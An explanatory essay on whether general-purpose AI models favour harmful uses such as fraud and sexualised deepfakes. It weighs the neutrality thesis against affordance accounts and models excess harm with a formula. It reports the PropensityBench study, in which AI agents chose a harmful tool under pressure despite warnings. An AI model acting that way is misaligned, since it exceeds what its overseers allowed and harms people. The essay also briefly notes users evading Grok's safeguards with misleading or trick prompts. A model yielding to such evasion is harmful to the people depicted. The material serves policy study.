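# Whether general-purpose AI models favour some harmful uses, and what that means for governing misuse

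## What it means for an AI model to have a use tendency

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People use them to draft letters, translate, write computer code and look up points of medicine or law. A small number of people also use them to defraud, hack or harass. Companies, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether a model contributes anything to such harm beyond being an available tool. The answer affects what makers should test before they release a model, and when they should be liable for what their users do.

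People use ChatGPT both to run scams and to identify them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes criminal networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets and to invent biographies for fake investment experts. In every operation it describes, OpenAI also saw targets ask ChatGPT about the scam and get a correct warning. The company estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as fraudsters use it to run them.

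The same model helped to write the lure and to expose it. A use tendency is a feature of a model that makes some kind of use more frequent, or more successful, than it would be if the model did not exist. One model can have many use tendencies, including one towards fraud and another towards detecting fraud. Whether it has a particular tendency is a question of fact. The neutrality thesis makes a broader claim, that artefacts carry no moral values and only their uses are good or bad, which roughly means that the purpose in both cases came entirely from the user.

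### The model, its uses and its misuse

The European Union's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the maker puts it on the market. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this breadth to how developers train such models. They train a language model to fill in words hidden from a large body of text. To do this well across arbitrary sentences, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for many other tasks. Other people can then adapt the model to a particular purpose, which the original developers need not know. Unlike a system that screens job applicants, whose makers can name its task, a single base model can write children's stories, legal documents and software.

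Harmful uses draw on the same skills as legitimate ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems that write functional code also help create malware. But no model is equally good at everything. The experts call current abilities "jagged" because systems that excel on difficult tests also fail at some basic tasks. A model's capability profile is the record of what it does well and badly across different tasks. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe one way to draw up such a profile, by grading each test question on how much it demands of several separate abilities and then measuring how the model's success rate changes as each demand rises. The profile matters for misuse because a model that translates fluently but gives poor laboratory advice will be more useful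 to a fraudster than to a would-be poisoner.

A user's experience of a model depends on its default behaviour as well as its capabilities. Default behaviour is what a model or its product does when the user has not changed any settings, including what it refuses and what it suggests. Suppose three companies build chatbots on the same model, and a user asks each chatbot for a message that impersonates a bank. One declines, another writes the message, and the third writes it and offers to draft a follow-up for people who do not reply. The three chatbots have the same or nearly the same capability profile, but they differ considerably in how much they help a fraudster.

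Misuse means a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It does not cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user, such as when a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient believes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. A request can look harmless and still serve a harmful enterprise. According to OpenAI, the scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

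A technology with both good and bad uses is usually called dual use, but the term has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In debates about research ethics, something is dual use if it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. The standard examples are nuclear fission and work on dangerous viruses. In export law, the distinction is between civil and military uses. The summary of the EU's export-control regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines dual-use items as those "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". Writing fraudulent messages is enough to make a chatbot dual use in the ethical sense, but it does not make the chatbot a military item. Under either meaning, the label indicates only that both kinds of use are possible, as they are for kitchen knives and nerve-agent precursors, and not how often the bad use happens.

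### Enabling, inviting and propensity

A model can add to misuse through an enabling tendency or an inviting one. An enabling tendency makes people who already want to do harm more likely to succeed, as when a fraud network uses a model to put its messages into good English. An inviting tendency raises the number of people who try. For example, someone short of money might ask a chatbot for ways to earn some quickly, receive a suggestion that amounts to a confidence trick, and attempt a fraud they would not otherwise have tried.

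One feature can have both tendencies. If a model makes fraud much easier, practised fraudsters succeed more often, and some people who had considered fraud but judged it too difficult now try it. The distinction therefore applies to effects rather than features. It is still useful because the remedies differ. Weaker capabilities, or refusals that hold up under pressure, would reduce what a determined criminal gets from the model. Changing what the product suggests unprompted might not affect that criminal, but it might do a good deal to deter someone who was only wavering.

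Risk modellers use related terms that only partly match these tendencies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It calls an increase in the probability of success "efficacy uplift", which is close to an enabling tendency. Its "volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, which can come from existing attackers or new ones. For example, a gang of ten may send five times as many messages, or four new gangs may form. Only the new gangs are evidence of an inviting tendency. The existing gang's extra messages are evidence of an enabling tendency, because its members already wanted to defraud people and now have a better chance of reaching someone who will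 pay.

Neither tendency is the same as a model's propensity, which is its own tendency to behave in a certain way. A use tendency depends on what people do. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) distinguish propensity, what a model would do, from capability, what it can do. They gave AI agents a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, and warned the agents about the consequences of using the harmful one. Then they made the safe tool return errors and applied pressures such as short deadlines. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing the harmful tool when the tool's name revealed the harm, and 59.3% when the same tool had an innocent name. These scores describe the model's propensity and not a use tendency, because no person in the experiment was trying to hurt anyone.

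A translation system with no propensity to deceive could still have a strong enabling tendency towards fraud, simply because it translates well. Propensities can still affect use tendencies. A model that tends to agree with whatever its user proposes may encourage someone who was undecided, and a model that tends to refuse gives a criminal less help. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities as a source of risk. But a test of propensity alone cannot show how many people will take up a harmful use or how successful they will be.

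### Counting the harm

A simple formula keeps the two use tendencies apart:

Harm = N × a × s × h

Here N is the number of people with access to the model, a is the share of them who attempt a given harm, s is their chance of success, and h is the harm per success. An inviting tendency raises a. An enabling tendency mostly raises s, but it can also raise h if the model lets a criminal target richer or better-defended victims.

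*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure. It multiplies the yearly volume of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. Its attack volume corresponds to N × a, but counts attacks rather than people. Keeping N and a separate can show whether harm grew because more people got access or because a larger share of them turned to crime.

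The subtraction is essential, since people committed fraud long before chatbots existed. Excess harm is the harm that occurs with the model minus the harm the same people would have done without it. With a small 1 for the values with the model and a small 0 for those without:

Excess harm = N × (a₁ × s₁ × h₁ − a₀ × s₀ × h₀)

Suppose a million people use an email service. One in a thousand of them attempts a fraud, and one attempt in twenty succeeds, which makes 1,000 attempts and 50 successful frauds. Each successful fraud does one unit of harm, so h stays at 1. The company then adds a writing model to the service.

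| | Share who try (a) | People who try | Chance of success (s) | Harms | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | – |
| Model doubles success | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| Model doubles attempts | 0.2% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 50 |
| Model doubles both | 0.2% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 150 |

Either tendency alone adds 50 frauds. Together they add 150 rather than 100, because the newcomers also succeed more often. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the extra 50 between the two tendencies, so a claim such as "most of the extra harm comes from capability" may depend on which tendency one counts first.

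The example assumes that newcomers have the same 10% chance of success as everyone else, but people drawn in by an easy tool may well be less skilled or less persistent. If their chance were only 2%, the doubled attempts would yield 120 frauds instead of 200. Because the s in the formula is an average over everyone who tries, a tendency that invites more attempts can lower s even as it raises total harm.

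Some risk models exclude inviting tendencies by assumption. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly risk that novices succeed in making a dangerous pathogen, with and without an AI assistant. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so the assistant can affect how well attempts go but not how many there are. This may be tolerable for pathogens, since many people seem unlikely to take up such a project on a whim. The same assumption would give an estimate of 100 frauds for the email service, when the true figure was 200.

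The share who try is also harder to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, the experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities of success. The researchers note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit. Even so, anyone who wants to show that a model leads more people to attempt misuse has to rely on the less certain estimates.

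### Why "most uses are good" does not settle the matter

In the bottom row of the table, fraud has quadrupled, but the share of people who attempt nothing harmful has fallen only from 99.9% before the company added the model to 99.8%. A survey of users would barely detect that change. The proportion of good uses depends only on a, and gives no information about s or h, or about what would have happened without the model.

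OpenAI's three-to-one estimate has the same limits. It counts uses, which differ greatly in reach. A fraudster's single request can produce a text that goes to thousands of phones, while a person who checks a suspicious message is usually protecting one bank account. The estimate is also the company's own, and it is qualified with "up to". It could still be correct, but a ratio of good uses to bad ones doesn't measure excess harm, whichever kind is more common.

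One difficulty with excess harm is deciding what "without the model" means. Most of the literature calls excess harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as the additional risk to society relative to existing technologies, closed models "or other relevant reference points", which allows many different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. A world with no AI is easier to observe than one that lacks only one model among many, because modellers can draw on history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its no-AI baseline from past rates of an event, incident reports and expert review.

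The choice of comparison can greatly change the estimate of excess harm. Suppose two rival companies each offer a model that would raise the number of frauds from 50 to 100, and criminals would use either. If only one model were removed, they would switch to the other, so the excess harm of each model, measured separately, is zero. Removing both would prevent 50 frauds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which comparison they make. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk may rise undetected if every company compares its model with those already on the market. The definition of excess harm given above removes one model and leaves people with whatever else they would have used. That is the right comparison for measuring what a particular model adds, but finding zero excess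 harm for each model does not show that the models together add none.

It also helps to state the result as a number of harms rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles a very rare crime may do less damage than one that increases a common crime by 5%.

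Positive excess harm also doesn't show that a model does more harm than good. The formula counts some of the protection a model offers, because a target who checks a message with ChatGPT may foil the fraudster, which lowers s. But it leaves out any frauds the model exposes by people who never used it, as well as the letters, translations and working programs that honest users got from it. In the bottom row of the table, the model leads to 150 extra frauds. If it also prevented 400 frauds by people who never used it, fewer people would lose money overall, and if it prevented only 40, more would, but the excess harm would be 150 in both cases. Someone deciding whether the model should exist would therefore also need to know how many of those frauds it prevented. Someone deciding whether its maker should change a default setting might not, since the change could remove many of the 150 frauds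 and leave the benefits almost as they were.

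## The case that tools are neutral

Many people take it as obvious that a tool is neither good nor bad. Sybren Heyndels, in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself" and that only its use matters. One of Fry's examples is GPS, a military invention that now helps deliver pizzas.

This is the neutrality thesis, and most philosophers of technology reject it. They usually argue from examples, such as gas chambers or city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. Few philosophers have defended the thesis at length. The main defence is Joseph Pitt's "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014).

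### Pitt's argument

Pitt's claim concerns artefacts, the things that people make to do a job, such as bridges and guns. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If an artefact embodies values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values from artefacts.
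3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only trivially.

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, which moves them to act. By this definition, a bridge has no values because it cannot endorse anything. If a value has to move people to act, it is natural to assume that they must be able to recognise it, and Miller suspects that this is how Pitt arrives at premise 1.

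Pitt defends premise 2 with an example. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but philosophers still use it. Pitt asks the reader to imagine the blueprint of an overpass and point to the racism. The obvious candidate is the height, but that is only one of many numbers on the blueprint, along with others such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a moral value and treat the rest as engineering. Pitt can't find values in the finished bridge either, seeing only bricks and stones, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

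A language model seems to support Pitt's view even better than a bridge does, because anyone who opened the model's file would see billions of numbers. Researchers can work out what some of those numbers do, but Pitt could treat that as a discovery about how the model works and still hold that people bring moral values to it.

Pitt adds that people disagree about which values an artefact has. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. An artefact's effects can also differ from what its designer wanted. If bus makers had responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower buses, the bridges would not have kept anyone from the beach.

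The word "trivially" in the conclusion refers to a case that Pitt concedes. Suppose engineers must choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, newer one. How much evidence of safety they demand before they switch depends on how much they care about safety and cost, so the ceiling reflects their values. But all human decisions reflect values in this way, so for Pitt, calling the ceiling value-laden only repeats that people decide according to what they value.

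Pitt also worries that talk of values in machines gives wrongdoers an excuse. Pitt argues that people who "choose to use this machine to commit that act" cannot then blame the machine. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher suggests why this view is so persuasive. For most of history, humans have made and used every technology, and people are comfortable giving those humans all the praise or blame. Danaher allows an exception for a technology that develops its own preferences and acts on them, but this has little bearing on misuse, which by definition involves a person who intends the harm.

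### Whether values must be identifiable

Premise 1 ties what an artefact contains to what people can find out about it. Miller objects that a value might be present even if someone fails to recognise it. The bars that divide a city bench into seats keep homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by never notice this purpose. Miller also imagines a blind woman who loves archery and collects mementoes of great archers. She could not recognise a good archer if she met one, but the archer would still embody excellence.

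Heyndels thinks that neither example works. The blind enthusiast might recognise a good archer from how she talks or how steadily she draws the bow. Even if the enthusiast could not, other people could. Heyndels compares this to the code behind the social network X, from which a programmer could tell whether the company boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. The purpose of the bench bars is likewise easy to overlook but possible to discover. To refute premise 1, Miller would need an example of a value that is present in an artefact but that nobody could identify, and Miller does not give one. It is hard to see how anyone could, since giving a real example would mean identifying the value.

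Premise 1 therefore stands, but perhaps only because it is vague. As Heyndels notes, Pitt never explains who has to be able to identify the value. It is also unclear what evidence they may use. If a historian with access to Moses's letters may identify it, premise 1 is easy to accept, but premise 2 becomes much harder to defend. If the bricks are the only permitted evidence, premise 2 seems defensible, but there is little reason to believe premise 1.

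Miller also objects that if a value is somebody's endorsement, as Pitt defines it, then artefacts cannot contain values by definition, and examining blueprints is unnecessary. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels agrees that Pitt begs the question, but points out that this is a problem for premise 2, not premise 1. Heyndels also thinks that Pitt confuses endorsing something with the thing endorsed. When people endorse fairness and loyalty, the values are fairness and loyalty themselves. A defender of neutrality could give up Pitt's definition and keep most of the argument, because the challenge to find the value in the bridge would remain.

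### Whether anyone can find values in an artefact

Miller answers that challenge by arguing that people sometimes read values directly from an artefact or its plans. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. A road sign marked "danger" expresses a concern for safety. Defenders of neutrality can reply that only the message concerns safety, since the same sheet of metal could carry any message. Miller responds that a message always needs some material to carry it, and that the material matters. A sign that is unreadable, or that distracts drivers by flashing too much, does not embody safety. Heyndels thinks a defender can grant all of this. Perhaps only certain materials can carry the message, but the sign has a message only because people interpret it that way.

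Miller's argument about the football stadium is stronger. Disagreement about what a stadium stands for does not show that it stands for nothing, just as one person's refusal to believe that a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars does not change its worth. The bill is worth that much only because people share a belief that it is, but its worth is still an objective fact.

Heyndels rejects premise 2 for a different reason, which is that it treats artefacts as mere physical objects. A full physical description of a bridge would leave out what the bridge is for. Heyndels argues that historians and sociologists can use ordinary research to discover an artefact's functions, and through them its values.

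A defender of neutrality could still point out that historians who study Moses's bridges rely on documents and testimony, from which they learn what Moses wanted. Heyndels accepts that the values in artefacts derive from human intentions, or from a culpable lack of awareness. Pitt could reply that the values were therefore in the people all along. The two sides may then agree on every fact about the bridges, including their height, their builder's motives and who could reach the beach, and disagree only about whether to call the bridges themselves racist.

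Miller denies that the dispute is merely verbal, partly because artefacts last longer than most decisions. If Winner's story is true, the bridges kept buses out long after most Americans had turned against segregation. This argument applies to some AI systems more than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change its default behaviour within days. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is more like the bridges because its maker cannot recall the copies.

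Miller also argues that neutrality would give engineers too weak an objection to building harmful things. If death camps were neutral, an engineer asked to build one could object only to its likely uses, and someone can always think of a good use to set against the bad ones. Miller may be right about death camps, but weighing likely uses is a large part of what a company or regulator has to do with a general-purpose model, and people who believe in neutrality can do it as well as anyone else.

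### Whether opposing values cancel out

Pitt defends what Heyndels calls the strong version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts cannot embody moral values. Because this is a claim about what is possible, a single counterexample would refute it, even an imaginary one. The weak version allows that artefacts embody values but holds that these always conflict and cancel each other out. An essay published by OEB Insights draws a similar contrast between an object at rest because no forces act on it and one at rest because the forces on it balance.

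Generality seems to support the weak version of the neutrality claim. The standard counterexamples are tools with a single use, such as a sea dike, which protects people from floods, or a gas chamber, which kills them. Neither has much opposite effect to offset that use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including both writing scam messages and exposing them, so the good and the bad might seem to even out.

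However, adding more uses does not bring the balance closer to zero. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, more tosses only make it more certain that about 60% will be heads. A model's breadth shows that people can use it for many purposes, but how often they use it for each one depends on what the model does well, what it does by default and what people want at the time.

Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI offers on X, shows how lopsided the use of a general tool can become. *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (Deepfake Watch, 2026) reports that xAI switched on a one-click feature for editing photographs on 29 December 2025. From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days around the new year were sexualised, or roughly 65%. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made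 Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Some of these images were consensual. KEYT, an American broadcaster, cites an analysis by the company Copyleaks suggesting that the trend may have started with adult performers who asked for images of themselves. Almost at once, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. The figures also come from a brief craze and don't show how many users would otherwise have used another program. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a general tool's uses naturally balance.

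An exact balance would not settle much either. A model that led to 150 extra frauds and prevented 150 others would still have a strong tendency towards fraud, and the people who lost money might not be the ones it protected. Heyndels doubts that it makes sense to add and subtract values, or that they would always cancel out if it did. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) describes digital technologies as "double-charged", with the good charge much stronger than the evil one. This view is more favourable to AI than weak neutrality and contradicts it.

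### How developers use the thesis

Developers tend to argue that tools are neutral when the question is who is to blame. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that the AI developers it studied held users mainly responsible, regardless of how responsibly the developers themselves behaved.

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The project had a public statement against unethical uses, and its leaders banned people who asked for help with pornography. Several participants still regarded the software as just a tool. One compared blaming the project to blaming the people who make paint and canvas, and asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop if a user put one person's face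 on another's body.

Many participants also argued that the technology was inevitable, since anyone who could not use their software would find another program. This differs from arguing that the software is neutral, because it amounts to a claim that the project's excess harm is close to zero. That claim could be true or false whether or not the software has bad values.

Some of what participants said and did is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm depends only on the user. One thought that people who wanted to make abusive pornography usually had little interest in how the software worked and "just want the end result". Built-in restrictions would therefore stop many of them, though a very good programmer could remove the restrictions. The leaders decided against restrictions, partly because they feared users would move to a copy of the software with no ethical rules. But they refused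 technical support to people making pornography, hoping to discourage them. Those who made these judgements evidently believed that a project's choices affect how many people misuse its software. They could still consistently call the software neutral, but its neutrality would then be no reason to leave the design alone.

X responded similarly to the outcry over Grok. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM is child sexual abuse material) reports that the company threatened users who prompted Grok to make illegal images with the same penalties as users who upload them. It also reports that when one X user wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen, Musk replied by repeating the warning to users. The comparison is poor because someone who draws with a pen needs some skill and chooses every line, whereas a Grok user supplied a photograph and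 a short request and left the rest to the software.

In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes the complaint, which alleges that the man opened accounts under false identities, wrote misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards and "abused the tool". According to Deepfake Watch, xAI stresses that Grok refused him repeatedly. But this defence depends on Grok's design. If a user is more to blame for defeating strong safeguards, the company is presumably more to blame when its safeguards are weak. xAI had also restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January. These changes would have made little sense if the design had no effect on misuse.

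### Why neutrality does not settle the question of fact

A model could carry no values and still raise the rate of a harm. The formula for excess harm has no term for values, and a good translation system can help a fraudster whether or not it carries any. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that people have killed with both pillows and guns, but that guns are "much more biased toward killing people". Pitt might object to the word "biased", but could accept that someone trying to kill is more likely to succeed with a gun.

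Pitt's point about choice is also compatible with this. A model could double the number of people who commit fraud even though each of them chooses to do so and deserves the blame for it.

A tool can also carry bad values without having bad effects. Suppose Moses did build the bridges out of racism, but bus makers then sold buses low enough to pass under them. Pitt's critics might still call the bridges racist, although they kept nobody from the beach. Proof that a model carries its maker's bad values would therefore not show that it increases any particular harm. And a company that could prove its model carried no values would still have to find out how many frauds people commit with it, and how many of those they would have committed without it.

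## The case that artefacts favour some uses over others

Most philosophers of technology think that an artefact can favour some uses over others, but they disagree about what favouring a use means. Some look at what the designers wanted, some at what the artefact lets people do, and some at how it changes what people want. These tests tend to give the same answer for a sea dike or a gas chamber, but they often give different answers for a general-purpose model.

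Two features of an imaginary chatbot illustrate the differences. The first is a capability. The chatbot can write fluent, persuasive messages in dozens of languages, and fraudsters use it to write theirs. The second is a default. Whenever the chatbot drafts a message, it offers to draft a reminder for people who do not reply. The company added this offer for sales teams, but the chatbot also makes it when the message impersonates a bank.

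### What the designers intended

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, argue that an artefact's values depend on its design. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, sets out their two conditions. The designers must have made the artefact to serve the value, and the features they gave it must be able to help achieve that value. A sea dike meets both conditions for safety, because engineers build dikes to protect people from floods and the dikes can do so. A kitchen knife can contribute to health by cutting vegetables, but it embodies neither health nor killing, because its designers made it simply to cut. A faulty pacemaker fails the second condition, because its designers meant it to help patients but it cannot.

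On this account, the chatbot's fluent writing resembles the knife. Its developers wanted a model that writes well and did not intend fraud, so the fraudsters' success does not count against it. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot happens to comfort lonely people, it does not embody comfort unless someone designed it to. A refusal that the company adds to prevent fraud does embody safety if it works, and a model that a gang trains on successful scam messages embodies something bad. The company meant the offer of a reminder for sales teams, so it does not embody anything bad, however many fraudsters accept it.

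Tollon raises two objections, both from the philosopher Michael Klenk. One is that identical objects can have different histories, as when an engineer copies another's design exactly but intends the copy for a different purpose. This could easily happen with open-weight models. Suppose a laboratory releases a model for translation, and a gang posts an unaltered copy on a criminal forum as a tool for scams. The two files are identical and would help a fraudster equally. Yet the gang's copy seems to embody a value that the laboratory's does not, a difference that doesn't help a regulator work out what the file can do.

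The other objection is that an artefact's original purpose never changes. If the company discovers that fraudsters like using the reminders and keeps offering them anyway, its original intention is still innocent. A defender of the account can reply that design continues after release. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks redesigns it each time, and once the company knows about the fraud, it has a duty to design against it. This seems right, at least for models that companies run on their own servers. But the duty depends on evidence about what users do with the reminders, which an inquiry into the designers' intentions would not provide.

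### Features with no innocent explanation

Miller's Values-Principle is a test for whether an artefact embodies a value, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the designers were thinking. An artefact may embody the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. Miller's example is a phone whose processor has special circuits for making selfies more attractive, for instance by blurring wrinkles. If the circuits are useful for nothing else, they embody a view about how faces ought to look.

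The chatbot's fluency does not meet the third part of this test, because people need it for letters, translations and much else. However, Miller adds in a note that the principle is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so an artefact such as the chatbot may fail the test and still embody a bad value. Miller's example is an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera falls outside the principle, but Miller thinks it may still reflect its makers' assumptions about who would use it.

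The reminders are a harder case, and the verdict depends on how one describes the feature. Offering reminders has an obvious use in sales, but hardly any when the user has just written a fake message from a bank. The company could point out that employers send fake bank messages to train their staff to spot fraud, but that might justify the feature only for customers who have shown that they run such training. So the principle is most useful for narrow features, and even there someone has to decide which justifications are reasonable.

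### Functions that nobody intended

Heyndels argues that values can also come from harmful functions that nobody intended. Some functions explain why an artefact exists. People make light switches, for example, because they turn lights on and off. Other functions contribute to a larger system, as when a car battery helps a family get to work. Either kind can be unintended. A totem pole may survive because it strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even if nobody in the tribe realises it. Later users can also add new purposes. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but that use helps explain why people went on making it.

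Companies would still offer chatbots if every fraudster disappeared, so fraud does not explain why they offer them. In this respect chatbots differ from dynamite. But a chatbot contributes to the work of a scam centre whether or not the company wants it to. Heyndels uses contributions of this kind to criticise technologies that worsen social inequality, including the HP camera, and argues that designers can be culpable for their ignorance. The argument would be easy to extend to crime, though Heyndels does not do so.

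The difficulty with this notion of function is that it covers almost everything. Heyndels calls it "extremely inclusive" and notes that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the global economy. The scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to assign dormitory places also relied on beds and electricity. To distinguish the chatbot from the beds, one would have to know how much each adds to the fraud.

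For intended functions, Heyndels instead compares an artefact's original purpose with most of its later uses. If both deserve the same moral verdict, the artefact embodies the corresponding value. If the original purpose was good but most later uses are bad, the value can change. Almost any popular chatbot would pass this test, because a model can quadruple fraud while well over 99% of its users do nothing wrong. A narrower feature might fail. Most of the images from the Grok craze, for example, were probably sexualised. Some were consensual, so it is unclear whether most were bad, but a few more such images could have changed the verdict with little change in the harm.

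### What an artefact lets people do

Klenk proposes to set designers' intentions aside and look at an artefact's affordances. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson and means the actions that an object makes possible or easy for certain people in certain conditions. A chair affords sitting to an adult, but perhaps not to a toddler who cannot climb onto it. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a bad value if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to oppose. The AK-47 assault rifle is therefore morally bad because it makes killing easy, regardless of what its designer intended.

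On this account, a general-purpose model can embody bad values even if everyone who worked on it meant well. The chatbot lets people defraud strangers in languages they do not speak, and there is reason to oppose that ability whatever the company planned for its sales customers. The chatbot also lets people write to relatives abroad, so it embodies good values too, and probably very many of both.

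Klenk recognises the danger of finding bad values everywhere. In a short comic film, a murderer attacks a victim with a spoon and takes years to kill them. A spoon therefore affords killing, strictly speaking, but an account that ranked it with the AK-47 would be useless. Klenk instead considers how easily ordinary people could use an artefact in a given way in normal circumstances. This leads to three questions: how many people would have the ability, given the artefact; how likely they are to succeed if they try in normal circumstances; and how normal the circumstances are in which they would succeed.

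If artefacts can favour uses to different degrees, a single model can be close to the rifle for one harm, such as fraud, and close to the spoon for another, such as poisoning. A profile of the model's capabilities would show this difference, which a single verdict on the whole model would obscure.

Klenk doubts that anyone can define "normal" without making value judgements, and hopes that people's practical interests will make its meaning clear enough. With AI models, those interests conflict. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help with fraud unless the user pastes in a long trick prompt from the internet. A company could reasonably say that normal users do not do this. A regulator could reply that fraudsters do, and that they are the people who matter. Misusers are by definition unusual, and for some harms the relevant group may be only a few hundred trained biologists. Instead of asking about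 normal users, it is probably best to specify each time who is using the model, how skilled they are and how long they spend trying. Klenk's definition allows for this because it includes a group of people and a set of conditions.

Another gap is that Klenk considers what people can do with an artefact, but not what they could do without it. A criminal who already writes excellent English gains little from a chatbot's English, but the chatbot still affords them the same fraud as anyone else. Klenk holds that a rifle on an uninhabited planet would still afford shooting, though it might lose its bad value there. An affordance can therefore be strong even when excess harm is zero.

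Most importantly, Klenk's affordances are conditional on what the user is trying to do. The rifle makes killing more likely if someone aims to kill. In the formula for excess harm, Klenk's first question concerns how many people have access to the ability, and the second is close to s, the chance of success. None of Klenk's three questions concerns a, the share of people who try. The account therefore covers a writing model that doubles fraudsters' success rate but not one that doubles the number of people who attempt fraud, although the two changes may do the same amount of harm. It supports claims about enabling tendencies but not inviting ones.

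### Grading affordances by force

Tollon tries to fill this gap by adding the user's psychology. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but it attracts only people who are thirsty. Tollon calls an affordance "meaningful" when it connects with a person's concerns in this way. Tollon also proposes to grade affordances by their force, from "inviting" to "demanding". (Here "inviting" refers to how an object attracts a user, and not to an inviting tendency.)

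Tollon's main example compares the AK-47 with a small handgun. Both can deliver lethal force, but Tollon considers the AK-47 more demanding because its designers made it as lethal as possible. Its greater lethality does not show that people who hold one are more inclined to kill. A handgun is easier to hide and to carry every day, so it might well be involved in more shootings despite being less lethal.

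A second example fits the idea of force better. British workers used to have to opt in to workplace pension schemes, but employers began to enrol them automatically and let them opt out. Tollon cites research that found a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers. The default had the effect of an inviting tendency because it led more people to take part.

So force seems to combine how strongly a product pulls people who have not decided with how much it helps people who have. Measuring these separately would be better, because a product can be high on one and low on the other. Tollon also gives no unit for force, and if force depends on each person's concerns, a model cannot have a single grade. An offer to follow up on unanswered messages might tempt someone who has just drafted a scam and is having second thoughts, while someone who wants a birthday poem would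 ignore it.

The pension result also does not carry over easily to crime. Automatic enrolment works largely because workers can join by doing nothing, whereas fraud takes deliberate action, and most people would also have to overcome their conscience and a fear of prison. Tollon is right that defaults can change how many people do something, but the effect on misuse could be far smaller than 37%.

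### Whether artefacts change what people want

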